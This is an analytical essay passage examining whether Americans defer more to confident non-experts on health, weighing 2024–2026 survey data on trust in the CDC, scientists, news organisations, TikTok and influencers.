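Trust in a health agency can fall without any loss of respect for expertise, and the fall may even reflect greater respect for it. The decline in 2025 followed Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment as health secretary. Anyone who thought the new leaders knew less than the old ones would have had good reason to trust the CDC's statements less. In line with this reading, SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* reports that the 1,650 adults Annenberg surveyed in February 2026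 were significantly more confident in the agencies' career scientists than in the people running them. They also trusted the major professional associations more than the agencies on specific topics.

People who lost trust in the CDC don't seem to have started trusting politicians instead. In July 2026, the health policy organisation KFF reported that trust in the CDC as a source of health information had held steady for six months, after large declines between 2020 and early 2026. Over the same six months, trust in President Trump and in state government officials slipped. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) found that Americans' average trust in national institutions was below 30% for the fifth year in a row. When people trust almost every institution less, a drop in trust in one of them is weak evidence that they now believe someone else instead.

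### Trusting experts but listening to others

People can also trust one source more but be influenced more by another. David Bersoff, who heads research at the Edelman Trust Institute, told Pearson that scientists are "not losing the trust battle" but are losing "the influence battle", because others outnumber them and scientists insist on sticking to the facts. On this view, surveys of trust would miss the change. The woman might sincerely tell a pollster that she trusts pharmacists more than neighbours, but hear from her neighbour every day and from her pharmacist twice a year.

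Some beliefs have moved away from what experts say. Heidi Larson's team found that the perceived importance of vaccines for children fell in 52 of 55 countries during the pandemic. This finding is more relevant to deference than any question about trust, because it concerns what people believe about a subject on which experts largely agree. But it doesn't show whom people had been listening to, or how confident those speakers sounded. Some people may have reached their view by themselves after a bad experience with a COVID-19 vaccine, which wouldn't be deference.

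Other striking figures have no earlier version to compare them with. An Edelman survey of 16 countries, published in April 2026, found that 70% of people believed at least one of a set of false or unproven health claims, for example that raw milk is healthier than pasteurised milk. Nobody was asking this in 1990, but the figure was probably well above zero then too. The chance of believing at least one claim also grows with the length of the list. If people had a 20% chance of believing each of five unrelated claims, 67% would believe at least one (1 − 0.8⁵).

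Colin Strong, a behavioural scientist at the polling company Ipsos, thinks that people are "redistributing" their trust to other sources of authority. Pearson mentions research in which people report high trust in family, friends and religious leaders, as well as scientists, on science and health. This doesn't show that trust has shifted, because people presumably trusted their families in 1950 too. In Pew's surveys, trust in religious leaders was lower in 2025 than in 2020.

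### Where people get their news

The clearest increases are in the use of social media for news. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) gives figures for TikTok. Two reports on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, *One in five U.S. adults regularly gets news on TikTok, Pew finds* (2026) and *Pew: 58% of U.S. adults call social media an important news source* (2026), add other figures from Pew's surveys. Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* provides the figures for influencers.

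| US adults who… | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| regularly get news on TikTok | 3% (2020) | 20% (2026) |
| regularly get news on TikTok (under 30) | 9% (2020) | 39% (2026) |
| call social media an important source of news | 43% (2022) | 58% (2026) |
| regularly get news from influencers | 21% (2024) | 21% (2025) |

Of the groups in this table, influencers most resemble the speakers in the popular complaint, and their row shows no rise. But Pew first asked about them in 2024, when they were already well established. The share must have been close to zero before social media existed, so it has surely grown over twenty years, though nobody recorded how. The TikTok figure for all adults was also the same in 2026 as in 2025, which suggests that the fastest growth may be over, at least on that app.

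Estimates of influencers' reach vary widely with the question asked. The blog Media Confidential (2026) describes a February 2026 poll of more than 2,100 people in which 57% of teenagers and adults, and 81% of those aged 13 to 17, got at least some news from influencers or independent creators. Pew's 21% covers only adults who do so *regularly*. Pew has also defined influencers more narrowly, as people who post regularly about current events and have more than 100,000 followers, according to NewsNation's *1 in 5 get news from social media influencers*. Most of the difference between Pew's 21% and the later 57% could therefore come from the wording, rather than from the audience almost tripling in a year or two.

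People can see more of these speakers without believing them more, and a person who gets news on TikTok may be watching a newspaper's account or a doctor's. In an Ipsos survey of more than 23,000 people in 32 countries, social media influencers ranked eleventh of twelve professions for trustworthiness, above only politicians, while scientists ranked second. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* that trust in national and local news organisations in the United States rose slightly between 2025 and 2026, across parties and age groups, while trust in information from social media hardly changed. The rise in trust in news organisations is contrary to the complaint, which predicts that people would be turning away from professional journalists.

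People may distrust influencers in general but trust the ones they follow, just as many people distrust politicians but admire one of them. A woman who follows a single nutrition channel and does whatever its host recommends can still honestly tell Ipsos that influencers are untrustworthy.

Exposure to confident strangers online can be a poor predictor of who holds false beliefs about aspirin. In the 2024 Annenberg survey, among people with no personal or family history of heart attack or stroke, those aged 60 and over were wrong about aspirin much more often than those under 40, probably because they remembered what doctors used to advise. If confident strangers online were the main source of bad advice about aspirin, young people would be expected to do worse, since 39% of Americans under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, compared with only 4% of those aged 65 and over.

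New sources can also replace old ones. If the woman's grandmother followed a confident aunt's advice about her heart, and the woman follows a confident stranger's video, both have deferred to a less-informed speaker, and there has been no rise. To find a rise, researchers would have to know how much bad advice people used to take from relatives, salesmen, newspaper columns and patent-medicine advertisements, and most of that advice left no trace. The neighbour's opinion of aspirin in 1995 reached one listener and nobody wrote it down, whereas a video giving the same opinion today has a public view count. Even if people gave and followed the same amount of bad advice in both years, far more of it would be visible now.
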